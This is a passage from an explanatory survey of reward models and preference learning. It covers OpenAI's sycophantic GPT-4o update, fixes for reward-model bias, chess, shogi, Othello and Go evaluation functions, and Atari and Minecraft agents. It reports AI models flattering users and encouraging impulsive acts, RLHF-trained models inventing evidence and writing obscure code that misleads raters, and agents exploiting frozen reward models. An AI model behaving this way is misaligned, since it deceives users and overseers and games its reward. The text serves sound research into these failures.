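The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

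Before release, the results of OpenAI's offline tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and the small number of users given the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no pre-release test that specifically tracked sycophancy. It released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

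OpenAI began rolling out the new model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

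OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when A/B results are good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some users try certain updates early, and explain the known limitations of new versions.

The A/B tests were poorly suited to catching this problem because they relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that OpenAI had just added to training. A model that had learned to please users would do well on these tests. How much the ratings contributed is uncertain, because the explanation is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not publish an experiment that removed the ratings and left the other changes in place.

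### Remedies

Developers can add training data that breaks the link between a superficial feature and approval. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the version with the exaggerated feature was marked as worse. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in the RewardBench score. Such corrections can also go too far, as in the newer models that penalise length.

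Another option is to subtract a penalty from the reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter language model with a penalty on length. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also overconfident, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. Length and confidence both raised the score, so when the penalty reduced the reward for length, training increased confidence instead.

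Lamparth and colleagues prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out that the correction moved a bias instead of removing it, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The side effects appear only in the answers that the policy produces after optimisation. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found that none had been reported with the evidence needed to show that the bias was gone. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the policies' answers.

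Fein and colleagues edited the reward model itself by comparing its internal activations on answers with and without a feature, such as hedging, and removing the direction in which the two groups differed. This reduced the biases for length, hedging and answer position, and all three corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method did not work well for sycophancy, because it reduced agreement with users who were right as well as those who were wrong. The length correction helped slightly in best-of-64 selection, but the team did not train policies with the corrected models.

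Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the example with two answers, the penalty is one point, which cancels the difference in scores and leaves agreement at 20%. They did not test the penalty in training. It also requires a reliable detector of agreement with false beliefs, one that the policy cannot learn to fool.

Developers can also score answers with an ensemble of reward models, for instance by taking the lowest score, so that an answer has to exploit all of them. Oprea and Bâra conclude from earlier studies that ensembles are more robust on unfamiliar answers but still have exploitable blind spots. If all the models learn from the same comparisons, they share some errors, which would explain the blind spots.

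Collecting new comparisons addresses over-optimisation more directly, because raters judge the unfamiliar answers that the policy has started to produce. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *v* *d* log *k* to the gold score. Four rounds would add twice as much as two. They did not test this prediction, which assumes that the constants stay the same in every round. But it fits the Google DeepMind experiment described earlier, in which continual updates worked much better than collecting all the comparisons at the start. Atari agents have also exploited reward models that researchers stopped updating.

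When a program checks the answer, as it often can in maths and code, length and flattery do not affect the reward. But the check can miss errors, so wrong code that passes a few simple tests can still be rewarded.

### Answers that raters cannot check

None of the remedies for bias in the reward model helps much if raters cannot tell whether an answer is right. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied this with two tasks whose correct answers they already knew. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The raters, who were experienced readers or programmers, had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program.

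For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general chat comparisons and one on judgements of this kind of answer. For programming, the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests, which resembled the tests the raters wrote for themselves. The table shows the results after reinforcement learning.

| Reward used in training | Change in raters' approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
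| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely changed. With the specialised reward model, raters were wrong more than half the time. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence for wrong answers and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the raters' tests. They learned to do this because it earned approval, although nobody had trained them to deceive.

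The models had only about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time would probably have caught more errors. But time pressure during data collection cannot be the whole explanation, because the specialised reward model learned from people who had judged without a time limit, and the policy trained on it still became more misleading.

This problem arises because the raters themselves make mistakes, so a larger reward model trained on more of their judgements would learn to reward the same convincing errors. In over-optimisation, by contrast, the reward model's scores diverge from the raters' judgements.

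Developers can at least avoid recording guesses as preferences. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure" or "cannot judge" without penalty and tracking how often they do. This helps only when raters realise they cannot judge, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment, many raters were confident in their wrong verdicts.

Hiring experts is a more direct solution, but asking them to work through detailed criteria may not improve their judgement. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts recovered known differences in quality better with direct comparisons than with scores on expert-written rubrics. The comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.92 minutes, against 4.73 for rubric scoring. For answers that even experts cannot check unaided, Gao and colleagues mention recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants help the rater, as a way to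 reduce this kind of error. They add that it has theoretical limits.

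## Learning to evaluate board positions from expert moves and annotations

An expert's move in a board game implies a preference for that move over every other legal move, so game records contain huge numbers of comparisons that didn't have to be collected separately. Paulsen and Fürnkranz (2010), in *A Moderately Successful Attempt to Train Chess Evaluation Functions of Different Strengths*, state the usual assumption that players choose a move because they prefer the resulting position to every other position they could have reached. In their chess data, each recorded move supplied about 29 comparisons.

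Researchers use these comparisons to fit an *evaluation function*, the part of a game program that scores a position without playing the game to its end. When fitted to expert moves, this function is a reward model for positions. A program needs an evaluation function because it cannot follow every line of play. With 30 legal moves in each position, two moves by each player produce 810,000 sequences. Many programs therefore use *minimax search*, in which they look a few moves ahead, score the positions they reach, and assume that each player will choose whatever is best for them.

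### Backgammon and Go

Tesauro had previously trained a backgammon network to score each move numerically. For his comparison training in 1988, he used 400 recorded games in which he had played both sides, with no comments on the moves. The new network had two identical halves, each of which reduced one position to a single number. The output depended on which number was larger, so swapping the two positions exactly reversed the answer, and the network's preferences could not form a cycle.

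In the largest and hardest category of positions, the new network chose Tesauro's own move 65% of the time, compared with 58% for the earlier network, even though it had only about 300 adjustable weights instead of 8,000. Its win rate rose from 59% to 64% against Gammontool, a commercial program, and from an estimated 35% to 42% against Tesauro himself. The earlier network had made a terrible blunder about once every two games, while the new one's mistakes were rarer and easier to understand. Comparing moves may not account for all of the improvement, because the new network was also trained on every legal alternative, about 20 per position, instead of only three or four.

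Coulom applied the Bradley–Terry model to Go in 2007. He treated each move as a team of features, such as capturing stones or lying close to the opponent's last move. A move's strength is the product of its features' strengths, and its chance of being played is its strength divided by the total for all legal moves. In his example, a move extends a group that the opponent has just threatened to capture (strength 11.37), and lies near the edge (1.49), close to each of the last two moves (2.84 and 3.08), and in an area that either player might win (1.41). Its strength is therefore about 209. Leaving one's own stones open to immediate capture multiplies a move's strength by 0.06.

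Coulom fitted the model to 652 games, and it correctly predicted 34.9% of the moves in other games. A program that always played the most probable move was very weak, because it made huge blunders along with good-looking moves. The model was much more useful for guiding a search. Coulom's program Crazy Stone evaluates positions by playing many random games from them. On a small board, it won 38% of its games against the program GNU Go without the learned patterns, 68% when the patterns guided the random games, and 91% when they also narrowed the search. The patterns helped pick out moves worth considering, and the search could then reject the blunders.

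### Shogi

Tesauro's first networks compared the positions immediately after each move. This comparison is misleading in games with exchanges of pieces, because a player who captures a bishop seems to be ahead even if the opponent will recapture on the next move. Shogi programmers therefore search ahead from each move and compare the positions that the search reaches.

Kaneko and Yamaguchi, in *Learning of Evaluation Functions by Game Records in Shogi*, describe how a program can learn an evaluation function from expert games. For each recorded position, the program searches from every legal move and stores the position at the end of the best line of play for both sides. It then adjusts the weights of the evaluation function so that the stored position for the expert's move scores higher than the others. New weights can change which lines are best, so the program repeats the search and the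 adjustment. Paulsen and Fürnkranz note that Arthur Samuel had already recognised and solved this problem in his checkers program of 1959, but later researchers seem to have forgotten his solution.

Shogi is a Japanese relative of chess in which players can return captured pieces to the board as their own. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), shogi programs played at amateur level at best until Kunihito Hoki, a chemist, wrote Bonanza in his spare time. The program learned its evaluation function from game records and won the computer shogi world championship in 2006.

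Hoki and Kaneko (2014), in *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search*, describe a later version with more than 40 million weights, most of them for particular arrangements of a king and two other pieces. They fitted it to about 4.5 million expert moves, which gave 368 million comparisons. Each comparison adds

1 / (1 + exp(0.0273 *d*))

to the loss, where *d* is how far the search scores the expert's move above the alternative. A pawn is worth about 122 points. If the expert's move is ahead by a pawn, the comparison adds 0.03, and if it is behind by a pawn, 0.97. The loss therefore roughly counts the moves that the program wrongly ranks above the expert's.

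Each comparison can add at most 1 to the total, so a few that the program cannot get right will not dominate the training. Kaneko and Yamaguchi explain that game records contain blunders and moves too brilliant for a program's search to find, and that training should not try hard to reproduce either.

The full version chose the expert's move in 37% of test positions. During training, a smaller version, with weights for a king and one other piece, went from winning 11% of its games to 59% against a strong program whose weights were mostly set by hand. A later form of Tesauro's comparison training, using the same features, never won more than 19.5%. In a separate test, Kaneko and Yamaguchi replaced the hand-tuned evaluation function of the program GPS Shogi with a learned one, and the modified program beat the original 76 games to 32.

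*Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018) reports that most top shogi programs adopted Hoki's method after Bonanza's victory. In the five years to 2013, no program with a conventional handcrafted evaluation function finished in the top five of the world championship.

The evidence from chess is weaker. Paulsen and Fürnkranz write that comparison training of its evaluation function made a crucial difference when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. But Hoki and Kaneko point out that Deep Blue's developers created or tuned most of its features and weights by hand, and that Tesauro did not say whether the rest were adjusted automatically. When Hoki and Kaneko added learned weights to a well-tuned chess program, it agreed with experts only slightly more often.

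### A comparison of methods in Othello

Runarsson and Lucas (2014), in *Preference Learning for Move Prediction and Evaluation Function Approximation in Othello*, tested several ways of learning from the same 1,000 human league games. Their preference learner compared the position after the chosen move with the position after each alternative, and learned weights that scored the chosen position higher by a clear margin. A simple classifier instead labelled every chosen position "selected" and every other position "not selected". They also tested Coulom's method and *temporal difference learning*, which here predicts who will win the game.

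The preference learner used 6,561 features describing patterns of squares and predicted 53% of the moves in 1,000 other games, well ahead of the other methods. Much of its success came from swapping the colours whenever White was to move, which effectively doubled the data by letting the program always learn from Black's point of view.

Part of the preference learner's lead over Coulom's method came from its more detailed features rather than its model of preference. Coulom's method requires features that are either present or absent, but a pattern in Othello can occur several times on one board, so its features had to be simplified. When Runarsson and Lucas gave the preference learner the same simplified features, its lead shrank to two percentage points. With a simpler set of features, one for each possible state of each square, Coulom's method was slightly better.

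The classifier did poorly, probably because its labels ignored which other positions were available. A mediocre position can be the best option in one game and a bad choice in another. Temporal difference learning with the simpler features learned that corners are valuable but not that playing next to an empty corner is dangerous, although it predicted moves slightly better than the other methods at the end of the game.

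Runarsson and Lucas then ran a league of 17 programs, each looking only one move ahead. The best preference learner beat every opponent head to head. It scored 1,134.5 points to 865.5 against its strongest rival, which was trained with a combination of temporal difference learning and simulated evolution. The rival was better at beating weak programs, perhaps because its training included more weak play.

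### Chess symbols as comparisons

Recorded moves show what a player chose, but published chess games often contain explicit judgements as well. Strong players, often grandmasters, analyse the games afterwards without a time limit and mark moves with standard symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| !! | Very good move |
| ! | Good move |
| !? | Interesting move |
| ?! | Speculative move |
| ? | Poor move |
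| ?? | Very poor move |

Wirth and Fürnkranz (2012), in *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations*, turned these symbols, which each rate a single move, into comparisons. Two symbols on different moves from the same position usually imply a preference between the moves. The second move may come from another game or from a line the rater suggested. In one example, Black can push a pawn, capture with the queen or capture with the knight. The raters' symbols rank the three moves in that order, which gives three comparisons.

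This approach does not require anyone to decide how many points a "!" is worth. It also tolerates differences between strict and lenient raters, because one may write "?" where another writes "??", but both will prefer a move marked "!". Fewer than 0.2% of the preferences directly contradicted each other.

Wirth and Fürnkranz also had to account for exchanges of pieces, so they compared quiet positions, in which no exchange is in progress, instead of the positions immediately after each move. To find them, they searched from the position after each move to a fixed depth of seven, then ran a *quiescence search*, which continues until it reaches a quiet position. If a rater had suggested a sequence of moves, they played out the whole sequence before searching.

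Their database held more than five million games. Of these, 86,767 had annotations, which covered 1.67 million moves. They found 343,634 symbols they could pair with a symbol on another move from the same position. These yielded 271,925 preferences, of which 190,143 remained after they removed ties and pairs they could not rank.

They used these comparisons to set the weights of 16 features in CuckooChess, a strong open-source chess program. The features included material, king safety and passed pawns. The table shows how often each model predicted the preferred position.

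| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Neural network | 68.7% |
| Random forest (a combination of many decision trees) | 68.6% |
| CuckooChess's original evaluation function | 66.2% |
| Ranking support vector machine | 65.1% |

The neural network and the random forest can combine features in more complicated ways than a weighted sum, which probably explains their lead. But a weighted sum was the only kind of function CuckooChess could easily use, so Wirth and Fürnkranz took the weights from the ranking support vector machine for their playing tests.

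They made six versions of the program, using from 5% to 100% of the comparisons, and entered them in three tournaments with 100 games per pairing. The original program had an Elo rating of 2,966, and a version with random weights had 2,332. The learned versions had ratings between about 2,520 and 2,640, and generally improved with more data. This shows that the symbols contain useful information, but a program rated 2,640 would score only about 13% against the original.

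The learned function was almost as accurate as the original on the raters' comparisons, but it was more than 300 Elo points weaker. This is probably because raters mark moves in interesting positions and rarely explain that losing a queen for nothing is bad. Such losses come up constantly in a search, so the evaluation function must account for basic differences in material. Recorded moves provide this information because every foolish legal move appears as a rejected alternative. Tesauro had warned that a network trained without bad options will tend to score everything highly. Some features were also too rare to learn reliably; one bishop feature had the same value in both positions in 99.7% of the comparisons.

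Wirth and Fürnkranz did not use the symbols that evaluate whole positions, such as "White has a decisive advantage". These symbols would allow comparisons across games and produce far more data. But raters may use them differently, so the researchers suggested comparing only positions from the same game.

### What a move leaves out

The method records a preference for the expert's move even when an unplayed move is just as good. If another expert chooses the other move in the same position, the two records contradict each other. To test how much this mattered, Runarsson and Lucas played random games from each option and removed every training position in which the chosen move was not clearly better than the next best. This did not improve the predictions. With many games, such errors may largely cancel out.

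A good move can also lead to a bad position. A move marked "!!" may be the only way to avoid immediate defeat, and a move marked "?" may miss a forced win but still leave the player comfortably ahead. Comparisons are therefore safest between moves from the same position.

The experts' ability limits how good an evaluation function learned from their moves can be. Hoki and Kaneko trained evaluation functions on equal numbers of games by amateur shogi players of different strengths. The function trained on the weakest group won 33% of its games against one trained on top players, and the function trained on the strongest group won 42%. Deeper search can partly make up for a weaker evaluation function. Their program won 78% to 94% of its games against a copy that searched one move less deeply.

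Even perfect imitation would not guarantee better play, because some mistakes matter much more than others. Kaneko and Yamaguchi saw signs of this in shogi. As training continued, their program ranked fewer moves above the expert's, but the number of puzzles it solved fluctuated without a clear trend.

### How self-play overtook expert moves

The rules of a board game determine who has won, so a program can learn from results without data on what experts prefer. Programs have done this since the earliest work on machine learning in games. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how Samuel's checkers program played against itself in the 1950s, which provided almost unlimited free training data.

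Tesauro's backgammon program Neurogammon learned from expert games and won a computer championship in 1989. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes his later program, TD-Gammon, which learned from self-play instead. After each move, TD-Gammon predicted the game's result. It adjusted each prediction towards the next one, and the last prediction towards the actual result. It began with random weights, so its first games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version given only the positions of the pieces roughly matched Neurogammon.

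TD-Gammon greatly surpassed Neurogammon when Tesauro added the features he had designed for the earlier program. A later version lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Robertie thought some of its new strategies were better than the usual human ones. Tesauro noted that backgammon experts had abandoned many nearly unanimous beliefs over the previous 20 years. A program trained on their earlier games would have learned those mistakes.

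Self-play took longer to surpass other methods in chess and shogi. In 2014, Hoki and Kaneko wrote that no published learning method had yet matched the best handcrafted chess evaluation functions, and the strongest shogi programs were learning from human games. In Go, DeepMind's AlphaGo combined learning from human games with self-play. Silver (2016) describes a network that first learned to predict expert moves and then played against itself with the goal of winning.

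AlphaGo Zero trained without human games (DeepMind, 2017). It started with an untrained network and used it with a search to play against itself. The network learned to predict the moves and winners of these games, which made the next round of games stronger. This resembles learning from expert moves, except that the expert is the program's own search, which improves along with the network. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) extended the approach to chess and shogi.

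Programs have since taken over some of the judging from experts. For example, *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) sorts 200,000 positions into winning and losing ones using a shogi program's scores rather than human opinions.

### Playing style and human-like opponents

Runarsson and Lucas remark that in many board games, making an opponent that is fun to play against is harder than making a strong one. Game results do not measure how fun an opponent is. In their tests, a strong Othello program trained by temporal difference learning and evolution chose very different moves from human experts. They suggest that preference learning could be used to imitate human styles, or particular famous players. For this purpose, the experts' mistakes are no longer a limitation, because the model is meant to reproduce them.

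Paulsen and Fürnkranz tried to make chess opponents that matched the user's level by training four evaluation functions on games by players rated about 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600. Chess programs are usually weakened by cutting their search time or inserting random blunders. A player rated 1,600 should score about 97% against one rated 1,000, but the function trained on the strongest group scored only 63.5% against the one trained on the weakest when both searched two plies (one move by each side), and 53% when both searched four.

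The functions did pick up some differences in judgement. For example, those trained on stronger players gave more weight to rooks on open lines. All four valued a queen at little more than five pawns instead of the usual nine, perhaps because weak players often blunder even after winning a queen. However, beginners are weak in large part because they overlook simple threats, and a program that searches even a few moves ahead will find most of them. To play like a beginner, a program probably has to imitate how people search as well as what they value.

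*AlphaDDA* (2021) starts with a fully trained self-play program and adjusts its strength to suit a human opponent. This can make games more even, but a program of the right strength may still play in a way that no person would.

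## Training video game agents from comparisons of short clips

A board game program can compare an expert's move with the legal alternatives, but in the Atari experiments described here, an agent acts about 15 times a second, and a single joystick movement usually means little. Researchers therefore fit the reward model to comparisons of short clips. Much of this work builds on the 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues.

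### Three processes at once

Their system runs three processes at the same time:

1. The agent plays the game, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's play and sends them to a rater.
3. The reward model trains on the raters' answers, and its updated weights go back to the first process.

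For Atari games, the reward model takes the last four screen images as input and outputs one number. Raters first compared 500 pairs of clips from an untrained agent, so the reward model had learned something before the agent began to train on it. The rate of comparisons then fell gradually, to half its initial level after 5 million steps of play and a tenth after 45 million. The reward model trained only on the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave enough weight to the agent's new behaviour. With 5,500 comparisons between pairs of 25-step clips, raters saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps, or about 0.5%.

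The researchers blacked out the score on the screen, since the reward model could otherwise have learned to read it. They also hid the loss of a life and the end of a game from the agent, because these signals reveal part of the goal.

The raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They played each game for five minutes, then chose the clip "in which better things happen". In Beamrider, for example, shooting an enemy ship was good and getting shot was very bad. Their instructions were to ignore how the agent had got into its situation and how many lives it had left.

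### Results on seven Atari games

Christiano and colleagues trained agents with human raters, with a simulated rater and directly on the true score.

| Game | Simulated rater, compared with training on the true score |
| --- | --- |
| Beamrider, Pong | Equal or close, even with only 3,300 comparisons |
| Seaquest, Q\*bert | Close in the end, but slower to learn |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
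| Enduro | Hard to learn from either |

On most games, agents trained on 5,500 human comparisons did about as well as agents trained on the same number of simulated ones, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 3,300 simulated comparisons. The researchers suggest that the human comparisons were less useful because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other and worked at uneven hours, so too many comparisons came from the same stage of training. Each human result comes from a single run, so small differences between games mean little.

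Q\*bert was the clearest failure. With a simulated rater comparing the clips, the agent's performance came close to what it achieved when trained on the true score, but with human raters it never got past the first level. The short clips probably confused the human raters, since a player has to change the colour of every block in a pyramid and each clip shows only a few hops.

In Enduro, a racing game, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true score. The game gives points for passing other cars, but an agent that presses buttons at random rarely passes any, so it has little to learn from. Human raters tended to prefer clips in which the agent made any progress towards passing a car. This rewarded the agent for intermediate steps, which is called *reward shaping*.

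The Enduro result partly reflects a weakness of the learning algorithm. The agent trained by human raters did about as well as agents trained on the true score with another algorithm, DQN. With simulated raters, the 2017 system scored about zero, while an agent that Ibarz and colleagues later trained with a version of DQN scored about 1,600 points.

The researchers also trained an Enduro agent to stay level with the other cars, which the game's score does not reward. They supplied about 1,300 comparisons themselves. The agent kept almost exactly even with moving cars for much of the time, although changes in the background scenery disrupted this behavior.

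### Why early comparisons are not enough

In another experiment, the simulated rater answered all its questions at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them. It returned the ball the same way again and again, and the rally could go on indefinitely.

Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. An agent new to Pong mostly misses the ball. Clips of its play can be used to train the reward model to penalize misses, but they probably contain few winning shots. Once the agent can return every ball, it already gets nearly all the reward available from the model. A rater who was still comparing clips could have preferred a winning shot to an endless rally.

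### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons are also of little use if the agent never does anything worth preferring. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to climb ladders, avoid enemies and fetch a key before scoring, and random play almost never gets that far. Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations by an expert game tester, who played each of nine Atari games three to nine times.

The agent first learned to imitate the demonstrations. A rater then compared clips of the agent's play, the reward model trained on those comparisons, and the agent trained on the demonstrations again, this time with rewards from the model. The main loop had 500 rounds of play, and after each one the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far. In some experiments, the system also created comparisons automatically by marking a clip from the demonstrations as better than a clip of the agent from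 early in training.

The longest runs used 6,800 comparisons, which would take a person about nine hours. Most of these comparisons came from a simulated rater. The table shows average scores from runs with demonstrations, simulated comparisons and automatic comparisons. The last column shows results for the same learning algorithm trained on the true score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
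| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

About 1,000 comparisons were enough to beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. They mattered most in games that are hard to explore, and without them agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons alone. Demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played poorly.

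Ibarz and colleagues describe the results in Pong and Enduro as superhuman, but the expert was a low standard for comparison, having lost at Pong by an average of eight points. In six of the other seven games, the agent scored well below the expert.

Seaquest shows a limit of learning from comparisons. The player's submarine has to surface for air, but the agent never learned to do this. The penalty for running out of air was small, and staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface is worth far more than shooting a fish, but the simulated rater only indicates which of two clips is better, so the model can learn the size of the difference only if it is also trained on clips with rewards in between.

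### Exploiting a frozen reward model

Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run of each game, stopped updating it, and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model was still being updated, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The predicted reward climbed steeply while the true score collapsed, much as happens when language models are over-optimised.

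These reward models had learned from a simulated rater that never made mistakes, so human error cannot explain the failure. The researchers found that the models tracked the true score well over 1,000 steps but less precisely over 25 steps. If a model gives reward slightly too early, such as when the agent approaches a treasure rather than when it picks it up, the agent could keep earning reward by repeatedly approaching and retreating.

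The first agent had not exploited these errors for long because the rater was still comparing its clips. Once a useless trick became common in its play, the rater saw it in the clips and preferred others, so the trick stopped earning reward. The researchers saw lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen. Even with continual updates, the score in some runs dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially when some comparisons were wrong.

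### When raters try to encourage exploration

The team also ran each game with human raters. Agents trained on their feedback did better in Beamrider than agents trained on the simulated rater's feedback, about equally well in most games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

In Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent could therefore gain reward by missing the ball, because the restart gave it an easy hit. In Montezuma's Revenge, raters penalised deaths, although the game score does not, and the agent became passive. Between 5% and 10% of the human answers were wrong. These errors made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare.

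Ibarz and colleagues expected people to be especially helpful in games that need exploration, because a person can see which direction looks promising. Raters did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, but this created what they call "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

The likely reason is that the reward model bases the reward on what is visible in the clip. If a rater prefers clips in which the agent heads for a ladder, the agent earns reward every time it does so, even if it never climbs the ladder. The same kind of feedback worked in Enduro, perhaps because an agent that keeps catching up with cars usually ends up passing them. Demonstrations avoid the problem because they show the whole route, including what to do after reaching the ladder.

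### Minecraft tasks without a score

These experiments are now dated. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that use one set of trained weights across several commercial games. It also describes tests in which language models must work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. In much of the newer work on preferences, researchers therefore start with an agent that can already play and study how to make it do what someone wants.

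Atari is a weak test of learning a goal from human feedback. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) point out in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the games reveal the goal, because an agent that plays badly gets stuck or dies. Even agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, achieve high Atari scores.

The BASALT competition used Minecraft, a building game where players pursue many different goals. It had four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of animals beside a village house, and build a house in the style of the village without damaging anything. The tasks had no score, so people who had read the task description watched videos of two agents and said which had done better. A rating system similar to Elo turned their answers into a ranking.

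*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reported the first results. The winning team combined imitation with hand-written rules, and the runner-up used imitation alone. The third team followed the method of Ibarz and co-authors but ran short of time and replaced the raters with automatic rules. These rules always ranked clips of a human player above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones.

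The third team's reward model correctly predicted more than 80% of these comparisons in every task. Yet training with it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team submitted a version trained only by imitation. High accuracy was probably easy to achieve because experts and random agents look so different that a model can learn to tell them apart without learning what makes a good waterfall.

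In 2022 the organisers supplied an agent that could already move around Minecraft and more than 600 hours of demonstrations. As Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, the winners again relied on scripts, along with networks that recognised animals and good places for fences.

| Entry | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Two expert human players | 2.43 and 2.17 |
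| Winning team | 0.73 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.32 |
| KAIROS, imitation with human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt, reward model after imitation | −0.38 |
| Random agent | −1.35 |

Both teams that tried to learn a reward from preferences finished slightly below the baseline, although they won prizes for their research. This is weak evidence against learning from comparisons, because each team could use at most ten hours of human feedback and four days of computing across all four tasks, and KABasalt had to spend much of its effort just getting reinforcement learning to run with the large pre-trained network.

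People made the final judgements in both years, since there is no other obvious way to judge whether a waterfall is scenic, but this took a lot of time. *BEDD* (2023), a dataset built from the 2022 competition, reports about 274 hours of human evaluation by people with at least five hours' experience of Minecraft. Raters called 80% of pairs a draw in 2021, and between 27% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. Better agents may explain the change, but the organisers also used a different pool of raters in 2022 and asked them to justify their answers.

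### Steering an agent that already plays

In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to play Bleeding Edge, a team combat game for the Xbox, using the same sequence of steps as for a chat assistant. They first trained the agent to imitate 9,875 hours of human play. Players start on a small island and leave it by one of three launch pads. The agent used all three, as people do, but the researchers wanted it always to use a particular one.

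The first agent reached a launch pad in 56% of attempts. Training it further to imitate 300 successful runs raised this to 89%. A simulated rater then compared whole runs instead of short clips. It ranked runs that reached the chosen pad highest, then runs that reached another pad, then runs that reached none, and it broke ties in favor of faster runs.

The reward model reused the agent's network to process the screen. It predicted over 90% of the simulated rater's choices after about 100 comparisons, which the researchers estimate a person could make in less than an hour. A reward model that used a random, untrained encoder instead was less accurate at every amount of data.

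Reinforcement learning with this reward model taught the agent to use the left pad consistently after about a day of play. The right pad should have been equally easy, but the success rate stopped rising at around 40%. The agent had four possible starting points, and only 1% of its earlier successful runs to the right pad had begun from those on the right-hand side. So in half of all attempts, it almost never did what the reward model would have rewarded. The researchers solved this by first training the agent to imitate the 20% of its own runs that the reward model scored highest.

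All the preferences in this study came from a simulated rater that could see exactly which pad the agent had reached. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that a real game designer's answers would contain mistakes. A designer might also want something vaguer, such as a cautious style of play, and 100 comparisons might not be enough to convey it.

### Getting more from each human judgement

In some systems, people rate an agent continuously while it learns, which is quicker than stopping to compare clips. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) reused data from an earlier study in which 50 people rated agents this way in three simple games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. Each person watched an agent for five or ten minutes and moved a rating between −1 and 1.

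The ratings were inconsistent over time. People seemed to reward an agent for exploring at first, then expected it to head for the goal, so nearly identical behaviour could get a high rating early and a low one later. A model trained to predict the ratings directly has to fit both ratings.

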